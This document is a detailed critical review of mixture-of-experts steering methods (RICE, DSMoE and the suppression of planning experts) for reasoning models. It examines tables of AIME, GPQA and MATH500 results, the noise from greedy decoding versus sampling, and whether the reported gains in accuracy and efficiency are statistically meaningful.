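Wang and colleagues looked for the best setting by trying one to five experts with nine multipliers, from 2 to 512, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They added experts in order of rank. The unedited DeepSeek-R1 solved 22 problems (73.3%). The table leaves out the results for three experts.

| Multiplier | One expert | Two experts | Four experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
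| 2 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 76.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 16 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| 32 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 64 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 70.0% | 83.3% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| 256 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 512 | 63.3% | 46.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

With two experts steered, the model solved 25 problems (83.3%) at four of the nine multipliers. With three, it did so only at a multiplier of 8. Wang and colleagues kept two experts and a multiplier of 64 for their later experiments, a sensible choice from this table because the neighbouring multipliers of 32 and 128 gave the same result.

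The results at lower multipliers are harder to interpret. With two experts, accuracy rose to 83.3% at 4, fell back to the unedited 73.3% at 8 and rose again at 16. The arithmetic doesn't explain why 8 should be worse than both 4 and 16, and chance is a more likely reason. The model used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one answer per problem. A slight change early in a long answer can change everything after it, and three different answers are enough to produce the whole dip.

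The decline at the high multipliers is far too large and regular for that. With five experts, accuracy fell from 73.3% at a multiplier of 32 to 50.0% at 64, 13.3% at 128 and zero at 256. With two experts, the decline began only at 256, and with one, the model still solved 19 problems at 512. Wang and colleagues report that the model repeated meaningless tokens at excessive strengths.

The strength therefore has to be lower for a larger group, but the search does not show whether this is because of the number of experts or the particular experts added. The top two are in layers 39 and 29. The next three are in earlier layers (14, 27 and 16), so any distortion they cause passes through more of the network before the model picks a token. They may also run more often. Testing the third, fourth and fifth experts without the first two would help separate these explanations.

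### With and without renormalisation

Wang and colleagues repeated the search for two experts with renormalisation. The last column of the table adds the share a chosen expert would have if all eight had started with equal weights.

| Multiplier | Accuracy without renormalisation | Accuracy with renormalisation | Expert's share with renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 22% |
| 8 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 53% |
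| 32 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 82% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 80.0% | 90% |
| 128 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 95% |
| 256 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 97% |
| 512 | 46.7% | 80.0% | 99% |
| 1,024 | 23.3% | 73.3% | 99% |

Renormalisation prevents the collapse, as expected from the arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it makes high multipliers safer. The table also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. Doubling the multiplier from 256 to 512 barely changes the renormalised edit, raising the share from 97% to 99%, but accuracy rose from 66.7% to 80.0%. That is a difference of four problems, compared with three for RICE's main gain on this test.

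They then compared the two versions on problems that they had not used to find the experts. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 63.3% with renormalisation, the same as for the unedited model, and 73.3% without it. The other tests were the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

| | AIME 2025 | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.3% | 91.9% | 49.5% | 79.0% | 70.9% |
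| With renormalisation | 63.3% | 90.7% | 52.7% | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Without renormalisation | 73.3% | 89.5% | 50.4% | 79.0% | 73.1% |

Wang and colleagues cite the averages as evidence that RICE generalises better without renormalisation. But these averages give the 19 biology questions the same weight as the 93 chemistry questions. Converting the percentages back into questions gives 159 correct answers out of 228 for the unedited model, 159 with renormalisation and 161 without it. The 4.3-point advantage is therefore a net gain of two questions, with three more correct on AIME 2025 and two more in biology, but one fewer in physics and two fewer in chemistry.

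The two versions could plausibly behave differently, because renormalising at a multiplier of 64 cuts the weights of seven experts that the model would otherwise use to almost zero, while RICE's usual version keeps them at full weight. However, Athmaram and colleagues found a case where controlling the total weight helped. OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, does not rescale its gate weights to sum to one, and they normally add up to about 0.4. When the researchers tried to make the model write digits by adding a constant to one expert's score, the total rose to about 0.98 and the attempt failed. Scaling the weights back to their usual total raised the share of digits in the output from 4% to 28%, though only 4 of the 40 outputs began with a valid time.

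The two results may differ because one edit changes more of the network than the other. RICE raises the total weight in two of DeepSeek-R1's 58 mixture-of-experts layers, and only when the chosen expert is running. Athmaram and colleagues change a whole band of layers at once. This explanation is a guess, because neither study varied the number of layers and the total weight independently.

### DSMoE's strength and number of experts

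Do and colleagues recommend much lower multipliers than RICE's, between 2 and 5, and about 1% of a model's experts. They tested the strength on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, using gpt-oss-20b and 20 subject experts:

| Multiplier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 76.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.3% |
| 5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% |
| 50 | 68.0% |

The drop at 50 fits the pattern in RICE. If Do and colleagues multiply gate weights, the arithmetic is also similar. This model runs four experts per layer, so an expert with an equal 25% share of the weight would have 62.5% with a multiplier of 5 and 94% with a multiplier of 50.

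The result with a multiplier of 0.1 is a bigger problem for the method. If the multiplier applies to gate weights, a value below 1 weakens the subject experts, yet accuracy was slightly higher than in the unedited model and the same as with a multiplier of 10. If these experts supply knowledge that the questions need, cutting their weights to a tenth should have lowered accuracy. A multiplier of 5 gave a larger gain of 2.3 points, but this was the best of five settings. Do and colleagues report this gain as DSMoE's biology result for this model, so they chose the setting on the same questions they used to measure the gain.

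Their test of group size doesn't support the recommended 1% either. In this model, 1% would be about eight experts, but the model scored about three points lower with groups of 5 and 10 than it did unedited. The edit hurt at 10 experts, helped at 20 and hurt again at 50. This could reflect which experts enter the group at each size, but it could also be partly chance. Anyone applying DSMoE to a new model would have to search for the group size again.

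### Recognising a bad setting

If an edit is too weak, the answers change little, and accuracy moves up and down by a few problems with no trend as the strength changes. Counting the tokens the edit affects is useful before raising RICE's multiplier, because a larger multiplier will not make the edit act more often. It also helps to compare the expert's average gate weight before and after the edit, since a multiplier of 2 raises an equal share of 12.5% to only 22% after renormalisation.

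When an edit is too strong, the text usually breaks down. The model repeats tokens, and its accuracy falls well below that of the unedited model. Shorter answers alone don't show that an edit has made reasoning more efficient. With RICE's two experts, the average answer on AIME 2024 shrank from 9,291 tokens to 6,270 at a multiplier of 512 and 4,378 at 1,024, but accuracy fell to 46.7% and 23.3%.

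Other failures make the answer longer. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on one MATH500 problem while forcing out experts associated with execution, the steps that derive new results. With 30 of these experts out, the model still solved the problem, but its arithmetic became laborious. With 100 out, it repeated a fragment of a multiplication until it reached the 16,384-token limit, without giving an answer. It still solved the problem with 200 planning experts forced out, so the number of experts alone does not determine whether an edit is safe.

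Text can be damaged even when it does not loop. Athmaram and colleagues checked how probable the edited model's output was according to the unedited model, using the average negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable text. OLMoE's normal continuations scored 0.8 per token and the edited ones 8.6. Restoring the usual total weight brought this down to 5.9, still far from normal. A somewhat higher score is expected, because a steered model should write something different from the unedited one, but a very high score suggests that the edit has disrupted the model's ability to write. The researchers also measured entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens, because a model stuck in a loop puts nearly all its probability on one token.

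Editing too many experts makes accuracy collapse at a strength that a smaller group tolerates. At a multiplier of 64, RICE reached 83.3% with two experts and 50.0% with five. Lowering the multiplier to 32 brought the group of five back to 73.3%, the same as with no edit, so the extra experts made the model more fragile without any benefit. The limit is tighter with forcing. Bandarkar and colleagues found that the model broke down when they forced in enough experts to fill every place in a layer, because the router had no choice left.

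## Testing whether answers improve

Wang and colleagues tested RICE mainly on competition mathematics. They had used AIME 2024 to find DeepSeek-R1's two thinking experts, (39, 182) and (29, 126), and to choose a multiplier of 64, so only AIME 2025 tests whether the edit works on new problems. For Qwen3-235B, they used that model's own answers to AIME 2024 to pick experts (70, 47) and (23, 115), and kept the settings from DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered every problem once, with greedy decoding.

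| | Solved, unedited | Solved with RICE | Tokens per answer, unedited | Tokens per answer with RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | 25 (83.3%) | 9,219 | 8,317 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 19 (63.3%) | 22 (73.3%) | 11,310 | 12,072 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 26 (86.7%) | 26 (86.7%) | 10,956 | 10,722 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 20 (66.7%) | 22 (73.3%) | 15,013 | 13,935 |

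Accuracy rose in three of the four comparisons and stayed the same in the fourth. Answers became shorter in three, but DeepSeek-R1's answers on AIME 2025 were 7% longer with the edit.

Wang and colleagues print excerpts from one problem that the model got wrong before the edit and right after it. The problem asks for the side length of a hexagon, which is 80. The unedited DeepSeek-R1 reached 80, ran into a contradiction while checking and settled on 1200/23, which cannot be right because AIME answers are whole numbers. The edited model also struggled through several approaches, then guessed that the answer was related to the harmonic mean of three given lengths and settled on 80. The guess was correct, since 80 is a third of that mean. Wang and colleagues describe this as deeper and more consistent reasoning, but neither version had a firm derivation of 80.

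### What three problems can show

A ten-point gain on AIME is three more correct answers out of 30. Both versions of the model answered the same problems, so they should be compared with a paired test, which counts only the problems where one version was right and the other was wrong. Wang and colleagues report totals but not which problems changed. In the best case for RICE, three wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong.

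If the edit made no difference to the model's ability, each changed answer would be equally likely to be an improvement or a loss. With three changed answers, the chance that all three go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. If the gain of three came from four improvements and one loss, the chance of a split at least that lopsided in either direction would be 0.375. Reaching the customary threshold of 0.05 would take at least six changed answers, all of them improvements, which would be a gain of 20 points.

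Pooling the two models' results on AIME 2025 strengthens the evidence a little. The models gained five correct answers between them, and if no answer got worse, p is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. This is the most favourable reading of the greedy-decoding results on new problems, and it treats the two models as independent even though they answered the same questions.

Chance can affect results even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, because the same model can give different answers on different hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of problems processed together). A computer rounds its results after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total, and that order depends on the hardware and the batch. In one example, two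 answers diverged at a word where one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Two small reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had standard deviations of 9.2 and 4.6 points in accuracy on AIME 2024 when run in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. If the full DeepSeek-R1 varied as much as the steadier model, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points (4.6 × √2), so a ten-point gain would be only about 1.5 standard deviations.

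Other tests show that changing the number format or batch size can change a greedy answer. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched six models between two 16-bit formats and found that 49% to 100% of the outputs changed, depending on the model and test. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which used the same software as Wang and colleagues, vLLM, found that putting one prompt in a batch of eight changed a Qwen3-8B answer from the 58th token onwards, though three larger batches left it unchanged.

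A different text can still reach the same result, so these figures do not directly show how many problems are lost or gained. But multiplying an expert's gate weight by 64 disturbs the computation far more than rounding does. It will probably change the text of many answers whether or not it improves the reasoning, and some of them will go from wrong to right or the reverse. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) presents repeated runs of AIME 2025 on several models and describes comparisons based on a single accuracy figure as questionable for a test of 30 problems.

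### Sixteen answers per problem

Wang and colleagues report a better test in their appendix. They generated 16 answers to each problem by sampling with the settings that DeepSeek and Qwen recommend (a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95). A temperature below 1 makes the most probable tokens even more probable. If two candidates have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 66% and 34%. Top-p then limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the total probability.

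Pass@1 is the average share of sampled answers that are correct. Pass@8 is the probability that at least one of eight answers is correct.

| | Pass@1, unedited | Pass@1 with RICE | Pass@8, unedited | Pass@8 with RICE | Tokens, unedited | Tokens with RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 74.8% | 76.0% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 8,822 | 9,001 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 68.5% | 67.7% | 84.7% | 86.3% | 10,875 | 11,294 |
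| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 84.0% | 85.0% | 93.0% | 91.6% | 10,946 | 10,706 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 82.7% | 82.1% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 12,546 | 12,373 |

The gains in pass@1 have almost disappeared. Both models did slightly better on AIME 2024, which was used to choose the experts, and slightly worse on AIME 2025. Each percentage is based on 480 answers, so the two models gave six and five more correct answers on AIME 2024, and four and three fewer on AIME 2025. In total, the unedited models answered 1,488 of 1,920 correctly and the edited models 1,492.

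Differences this small are well within the usual noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran nine smaller models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between single runs. The paper recommends averaging at least ten runs on AIME, which Wang and colleagues did. Even so, *Light-R1* (2025) reports that runs of the same model can differ by more than three points with 16 or fewer answers per problem, and by around one point with 64. With eight answers per problem, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured standard deviations of roughly two to six points on AIME 2024.

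A small benefit therefore remains possible. Across all 1,920 answers, the standard error of the difference between the edited and unedited models is at most about 1.4 points. The results are consistent with anything from a loss of two or three points to a gain of about three on these 60 problems, but not with an average gain close to ten.

Pass@8 rose in three comparisons and fell in one, by between 0.9 and 1.6 points. It is a delicate measure when there are only 16 answers per problem. The usual estimator, as *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives it, works out how often a random choice of k answers out of n would include at least one of the c correct ones, then averages over the problems:

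pass@k = average of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With n = 16 and k = 8, a problem contributes 0 to pass@8 if none of its answers are correct, 0.5 if one is and 0.77 if two are. A single correct answer to a problem the model otherwise never solves therefore raises pass@8 on AIME by 1.7 points but pass@1 by only 0.2. If Wang and colleagues used this estimator, one such answer could account for their largest pass@8 gain, 1.6 points for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025.

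### Choosing the best of 45 settings

The sampled results also help explain the jump to 83.3% on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues tried 45 combinations of multiplier and number of experts on those 30 problems and reported the accuracy of one of the best. Picking the highest of many noisy results favours lucky settings as well as good ones. If mild edits had no effect and single runs varied around 75% with a standard deviation of five points, the best of 20 independent runs would still average about 84%.

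The actual search looks much like this. Combining multipliers from 2 to 32 with one, two, four or five experts gives 20 fairly mild settings. DeepSeek-R1's best score across them was 83.3%, and its average was 74.8%, the same as its sampled accuracy without any edit. The exact match is a coincidence, but it fits the idea that most of these edits neither helped nor hurt.

In the search, the multipliers on either side of 64 did as well as 64 itself. This suggests a real effect, because a single lucky setting would not normally have two neighbours that did equally well. However, neighbouring multipliers might lead the model to write similar answers, in which case the three results partly reflect the same luck. The sampled test used the same problems, the same experts and, as far as the paper indicates, the same multiplier, and accuracy was 76.0%.

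The search did not use AIME 2025, so this bias does not affect the ten-point gain on it, but the gain disappeared when the gate weights were renormalised.

### Does sampling dilute the effect?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experts generalise poorly from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 when measured by pass@1. They suggest that top-p sampling "partially dilutes the effectiveness" of the edit. This could happen if, for example, the edit raised the probability of a good next step from 48% to 52%, with one alternative taking the rest. Greedy decoding would switch from never choosing the good step to always choosing it, while sampling at a temperature of 0.6 would choose it about 53% of the time, up from about 47%.

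For the same reason, greedy decoding is a poor measure of small effects. It would magnify a four-point change in the wrong direction just as much, and rounding alone can change a choice that close. The sampled share better measures how much the edit has changed the model's reasoning.

Dilution should also leave a smaller gain, but DeepSeek-R1's pass@1 on AIME 2025 fell. That drop could be noise, so it does not rule out dilution. Still, if dilution made the benefit indistinguishable from zero, the sampled data provide no evidence of it.

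The results for Qwen3-235B are harder to reconcile with dilution. On AIME 2025, the unedited model solved 66.7% of the problems with greedy decoding but averaged 82.7% with sampling. RICE raised the greedy score to 73.3%, still nine points below the unedited model's sampling average. Greedy decoding lowered the unedited model's score by the equivalent of about five problems, and the edit recovered two.

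In the model card for Qwen3-235B, Qwen tells users not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode, because it can reduce performance and cause endless repetition. Repetition might also explain why the unedited model's answers averaged 15,013 tokens with greedy decoding and 12,546 with sampling. If so, the edit may have helped by breaking a few loops, which is useful but different from improving the reasoning. Reading the answers would show whether this happened. The problem does not appear on AIME 2024, where greedy decoding did slightly better than sampling.

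Sampling does not generally hurt modified models. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a different method for making reasoning more efficient and found that sampling improved both the original and the modified model, mainly by reducing repetition.

Pass@1 measures the accuracy of one attempt. The 16 answers make that measurement precise, but a user needs to generate only one. This weakens Wang and colleagues' further argument that RICE with greedy decoding avoids extensive sampling by giving correct answers in one attempt. For Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, a single sampled answer from the unedited model is more likely to be right than the greedy answer with RICE.

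Raising the temperature in steps from 0 to 0.6 would test dilution directly by showing whether the gain shrinks steadily. Repeating the greedy runs on different hardware would show whether there is a stable gain to dilute.

### Comparison with prompts and word penalties

Wang and colleagues compared RICE with two simpler methods on DeepSeek-R1. In the first, they prompted the model to complete every idea, skip no steps and keep its response brief, among other things. They placed one version of the prompt before the opening thinking tag and another after it. In the second, they made thinking markers such as "Alternatively" less likely during generation, using a variant of a technique that several of them had proposed in their study of underthinking.

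| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Solved out of 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.3% | 63.3% | 41 | 68.3% |
| Prompt after the tag | 76.7% | 66.7% | 43 | 71.7% |
| Prompt before the tag | 76.7% | 73.3% | 45 | 75.0% |
| Word penalty | 80.0% | 73.3% | 46 | 76.7% |
| RICE | 83.3% | 73.3% | 47 | 78.3% |

The paper gives RICE's average as 78.7%, but its two scores, 83.3% and 73.3%, average 78.3%. At that average, RICE solved one more problem out of 60 than the word penalty and two more than the better prompt. According to the abstract, RICE "substantially outperforms" such techniques, but a lead of one problem is far too small to support that claim.

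RICE's entire lead comes from AIME 2024, the test Wang and colleagues used to tune it. They describe no similar search for the best prompt or penalty. On AIME 2025, RICE, the word penalty and the prompt before the tag each solved 22 problems, so a user satisfied with greedy decoding could first try the prompt, which doesn't require changing the model's internals.

Every method beat the unedited model, so all of them may have helped to some degree, or the unedited model may have scored low by chance in the greedy run. Its average with sampling was 71.7%, more than three points above its greedy average and equal to the result for the prompt after the tag. The prompts and the word penalty were not tested with sampling, so it is unclear whether their gains would hold there.

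### Side effects on general ability

An edit that helped with mathematics could damage the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions. To check for this, Wang and colleagues drew 50 queries at random from ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult queries on varied topics. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo compare DeepSeek-R1's answer to each query with one from an older model, GPT-4-0613.

| Experts amplified | Score | Tokens per answer |
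|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 2,919 |
| Mathematics | 92.0% | 2,933 |
| Biology | 93.0% | 3,072 |
| Chemistry | 94.0% | 3,332 |

The physics experts are the same two as the mathematics experts, so their results are identical. None of the edits lowered the score, which makes a severe loss of general ability unlikely. RICE's usual pair also left answer length almost unchanged.

The test could easily have missed smaller losses. Each of the 50 queries is worth two points, so the mathematics experts' one-point advantage is half a query, presumably a tie. The opponent was also so weak that the unedited DeepSeek-R1 scored 91% against it, so a somewhat worse version might have won most of the same comparisons. Asking the judge to compare edited and unedited answers directly would have been more sensitive.

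The higher scores don't establish an improvement either. The chemistry experts' three-point gain amounts to one and a half queries, and their answers were 14% longer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies found that answer length biases language-model judges, so the extra text alone may have raised the experts' score.

### The conference version and independent reruns

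Wang and colleagues published RICE in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. The earlier abstract says the method improves "reasoning performance", while the conference abstract says it improves "reasoning depth and efficiency". Both call the accuracy gains noticeable and consistent. That description fits the greedy results better than the sampled ones, where pass@1 rose on one year's problems and fell on the next year's.

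Reviewers judged the work worth publishing, but reviewing does not involve repeating the experiments. No one appears to have independently rerun them on DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B. Later tests of RICE used models with at most 120 billion parameters. Cost may be one reason, since Wang and colleagues needed 16 Nvidia H20 processors to run DeepSeek-R1.

A rerun should also identify Qwen3-235B's experts afresh. The paper's list of that model's mathematics experts repeats the list for DeepSeek-R1, including (39, 182), although Qwen3-235B has only 128 experts per layer. This is probably a copying error, because the results list (70, 47) and (23, 115) instead.

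A useful rerun would sample about 64 answers per problem, the number at which *Light-R1* found that scores settled to within about a point. It would also need more problems, since extra answers to the same 30 cannot show how the edit performs on others. Earlier years of AIME could supply them, but the researchers would need to allow for the chance that the models were trained on those problems.

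## Testing whether reasoning gets shorter without losing accuracy

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng wanted shorter reasoning at the same accuracy, whereas the RICE team mainly wanted more accurate answers. To shorten the reasoning, Wang and colleagues forced reasoning-step experts into or out of the router's selection during generation.

The researchers tested four models: Google's Gemma-4-26B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They ran each model on MATH500, AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond and AICrypto, a multiple-choice cryptography test in which a question can have several correct options. They kept the expert sets they had already chosen using development problems. For AICrypto, they had used the same mathematics development problems as for MATH500, so no cryptography question influenced the choice. They sampled eight answers from each model per AIME problem and three per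 question on the other tests.

The table shows how steering changed the number of generated tokens, with the change in accuracy, in percentage points, in parentheses.

| | MATH500 | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | AICrypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | −32.2% (0.0) | −24.9% (+2.2) | −21.2% (−0.5) | −44.9% (+2.2) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −23.1% (+0.6) | −22.0% (+2.1) | −19.8% (−0.3) | −30.0% (+1.0) |
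| Qwen3.6-35B | −62.4% (+0.4) | −18.6% (0.0) | −23.9% (+1.5) | −63.3% (+0.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b | −33.3% (+1.1) | −30.9% (+3.3) | −37.6% (+0.5) | −56.0% (+0.5) |

Token counts fell in all 16 settings, by a median of 30.4% and a maximum of 63.3%. Accuracy rose in 12 settings, stayed the same in two and fell in two, by no more than 0.5 points. Random groups of experts of the same size mostly made the answers longer.

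The savings averaged 43.2% on MATH500 and AICrypto, which are easier for these models, and 24.9% on AIME and GPQA Diamond. This fits what *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found in eight other reasoning models. On easier problems, those models reached a first answer earlier and then re-checked it more often, so there was more to cut.

The changes in accuracy are too small to interpret one by one. With eight answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, the largest gain, 3.3 points, is eight more correct answers out of 240. That is within the noise that *Stepwise Think-Critique* found with eight answers per problem. The same noise could hide a real loss of a point or two in any single setting. An average loss across all 16 settings is unlikely, though, because accuracy rose in 12 and fell in only two. If steering had no effect on accuracy, a split at least that uneven would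 have a probability of about 0.013. That figure treats the settings as independent, but they are not fully independent because the four models answered the same questions.

### Compared with asking for brevity

A user could also just ask the model to be brief. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng tested this by instructing the model, in a system prompt, to put accuracy first, reason concisely, avoid unnecessary re-checks and commit to an answer once it was confident.

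| | MATH500 | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | AICrypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | −27.3% (−0.6) | +0.6% (−7.3) | −9.1% (+0.3) | −18.6% (−0.7) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −17.4% (−0.6) | −5.7% (−1.7) | −14.0% (−2.5) | −12.1% (+0.6) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −29.3% (+0.3) | −12.0% (−1.7) | −16.7% (−1.6) | −36.0% (+0.7) |
| gpt-oss-120b | −30.3% (−0.3) | −10.0% (−5.4) | −13.2% (+0.5) | −19.5% (0.0) |

Steering saved more tokens than the prompt in every setting, and the prompt's median saving was only about 15%. The gap was small on MATH500 for Gemma-4 and gpt-oss, where the prompt saved most of the tokens that steering did, with almost no loss of accuracy. The gap was clearest on AIME, where the prompt lowered accuracy in all four models, by four points on average, while steering raised it by about two.

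The comparison favours steering in one respect, because the researchers searched for the best expert set on development problems but describe only one prompt. A prompt's wording can affect how much it shortens reasoning. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested several instructions on another model, Qwen3-14B. One that stated a token limit and asked for concision shortened typical reasoning by 12–17%. Another, which asked the model to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer, cut the median length on MMLU-Pro questions by 37%, from 1,083 tokens to 679. A prompt chosen as carefully as the expert sets might narrow the gap.

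### Why suppressing planning works

The expert sets that performed best on the development problems all suppressed planning experts, and some also included edits to reflection or restatement experts. This was unexpected because overthinking looks like too much checking, which makes reflection the natural target, and planning seems indispensable.

To compare the kinds of step, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng suppressed the experts for one kind at a time in Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 100 MATH500 problems:

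| Suppressed experts | Change in tokens |
|---|---|
| Planning | −22% |
| Restatement | +1% |
| Reflection | +5% |
| Execution | +52% |

A stronger edit to the execution experts reduced accuracy to 40%. Suppressing restatement experts more than doubled the rounds of checking after the answer, although the text grew by only 1%.

Their explanation is that each round of re-checking begins with a plan, such as "Let me check again" or "Alternatively, let me compute it directly". Suppressing reflection makes the model express fewer doubts, but it still makes these plans and carries out the checks. When planning is suppressed, the model still plans, but its next plan tends to be to finish, which removes the whole round, including its doubts, calculations and repetitions.

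The explanation depends on the 2026 labeling scheme, in which "Let me check again" is planning, not reflection. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already cut tokens by 11.8% to 50.4% by shifting a model's hidden states away from "reflection" and "transition" thoughts. It sorted thoughts by keyword, and "Alternatively" marked a transition. Some of the thoughts it suppressed would therefore be classed as planning in the 2026 scheme, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

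*SEAL* also suggests that planning may not be the best target everywhere. It reports a test that lowered the probability of the marker words themselves in two small models without experts. On MATH500, penalising transition words saved 19% of the tokens in the smaller model, while penalising reflection words saved 2%. In the larger model, the savings were 4% and 14%. *Reflection Steering* (2026), another method that edits hidden states, still targets reflection.

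### The battalion problem

The MATH500 problem that exposed the damage from suppressing execution experts also shows how the other edits work. It asks how many different battalions of 4 upper-class and 8 lower-class soldiers can be formed from 5 upper-class and 10 lower-class soldiers. There are 5 ways to choose 4 from 5 and 45 ways to choose 8 from 10, so the answer is 5 × 45 = 225. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng counted what Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote under each edit:

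| Suppressed experts | Tokens | Sentence that first gives the answer | Re-checks after it | Doubts | Planning sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,494 | 31 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Planning (200) | 1,076 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Reflection (100) | 1,579 | 38 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Restatement (100) | 1,866 | 43 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Execution (30) | 1,758 | 64 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Execution (100) | 16,384 | never | – | 19 | 40 |

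The unmodified model reached 225, wrote "Wait, is that all?" and started again. It recalculated both counts, then worked out the 45 again by choosing which 2 of the 10 soldiers to leave out, and once more from factorials. After another check, it answered 225.

With planning experts suppressed, the model reached the answer at almost the same point. Its reasoning still included doubts about whether the problem contained a hidden restriction, but it resolved them by referring back to the question. It repeated the 5 and the 45 without deriving them again and used 28% fewer tokens in total.

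Suppressing reflection experts cut the doubts from seven to three, as intended. But planning sentences rose from 10 to 15, and the model went through the same four rounds of checking, deriving the 45 twice more. With restatement experts suppressed, the model had to derive earlier results again because it could not quote them to end a check, and each derivation led to new doubts.

With 30 execution experts suppressed, the model calculated the number of ways to choose 8 from 10 by writing out 10! as 3,628,800 and dividing it by 80,640 through trial multiplication, instead of simplifying to 10 × 9 / 2. It needed twice as many sentences to reach 225.

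Each row is one sample, and the sizes of the effects are not typical. Suppressing restatement increased the token count by 25% here, but by only 1% on average over the 100 problems. The planning edit covered twice as many experts as the reflection edit, so we can't tell from this example whether a larger reflection edit would also have removed some checks.

### Steering only after the first answer

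If planning experts mainly start re-checks, suppressing them should matter only after the model has an answer. Most of the reasoning usually comes after that point. On the first 100 MATH500 problems, the unmodified models first gave an answer at a median of 8% of the way through the reasoning for Qwen3.6, 11% for Qwen3 and 21% for Gemma-4. Between 82% and 88% of their planning sentences came after that first answer.

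Wang, Fayyaz and Peng split each of Qwen3.6's responses to these problems just after the first answer and steered only one side of the split. Steering only before the split changed little. The model reached its first answer in 422 tokens instead of 441, and the text that followed was as long as usual. Steering only after the split saved as many tokens as steering throughout.

Other studies support the view that most of the later text is unnecessary. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer. Gemma-4-26B had typically settled on its final answer after 13–23% of the tokens, close to the 21% above. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, took 43–68%, so the potential saving varies between models. The researchers also altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025.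 The model kept its answer in 95% of cases when the altered numbers came after it had settled, compared with 61% when they came before.

Re-checking has some value. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning after the first candidate answer added between 1.4 and 3.5 points to accuracy, although more than 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. When they stopped the reasoning early, token use fell by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9%. Suppressing planning experts reduced token use more in most settings with no comparable loss of accuracy, perhaps because it lets the model finish a useful check. This comparison is rough because the two studies mostly used different models.

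The cut test also used only fairly easy problems, on which Qwen3.6 reached an answer within a few hundred tokens. Planning matters more while the model is still looking for a solution. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took ten difficult problems and regenerated the rest of an answer 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it. Before the model had settled on an answer, planning and backtracking sentences influenced the final result more than calculations did. The AIME results suggest that suppression does no serious harm at this stage, but nobody has repeated the cut test on problems that hard.

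### The jump from 84% to 97%

Steering after the first answer also raised Qwen3.6's accuracy on the 100 problems from 84% to 97%. The model answered each problem only once, but a 13-point gain is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If every changed answer was an improvement, the probability of all 13 changing in the same direction would be about 0.0002 if steering made no difference.

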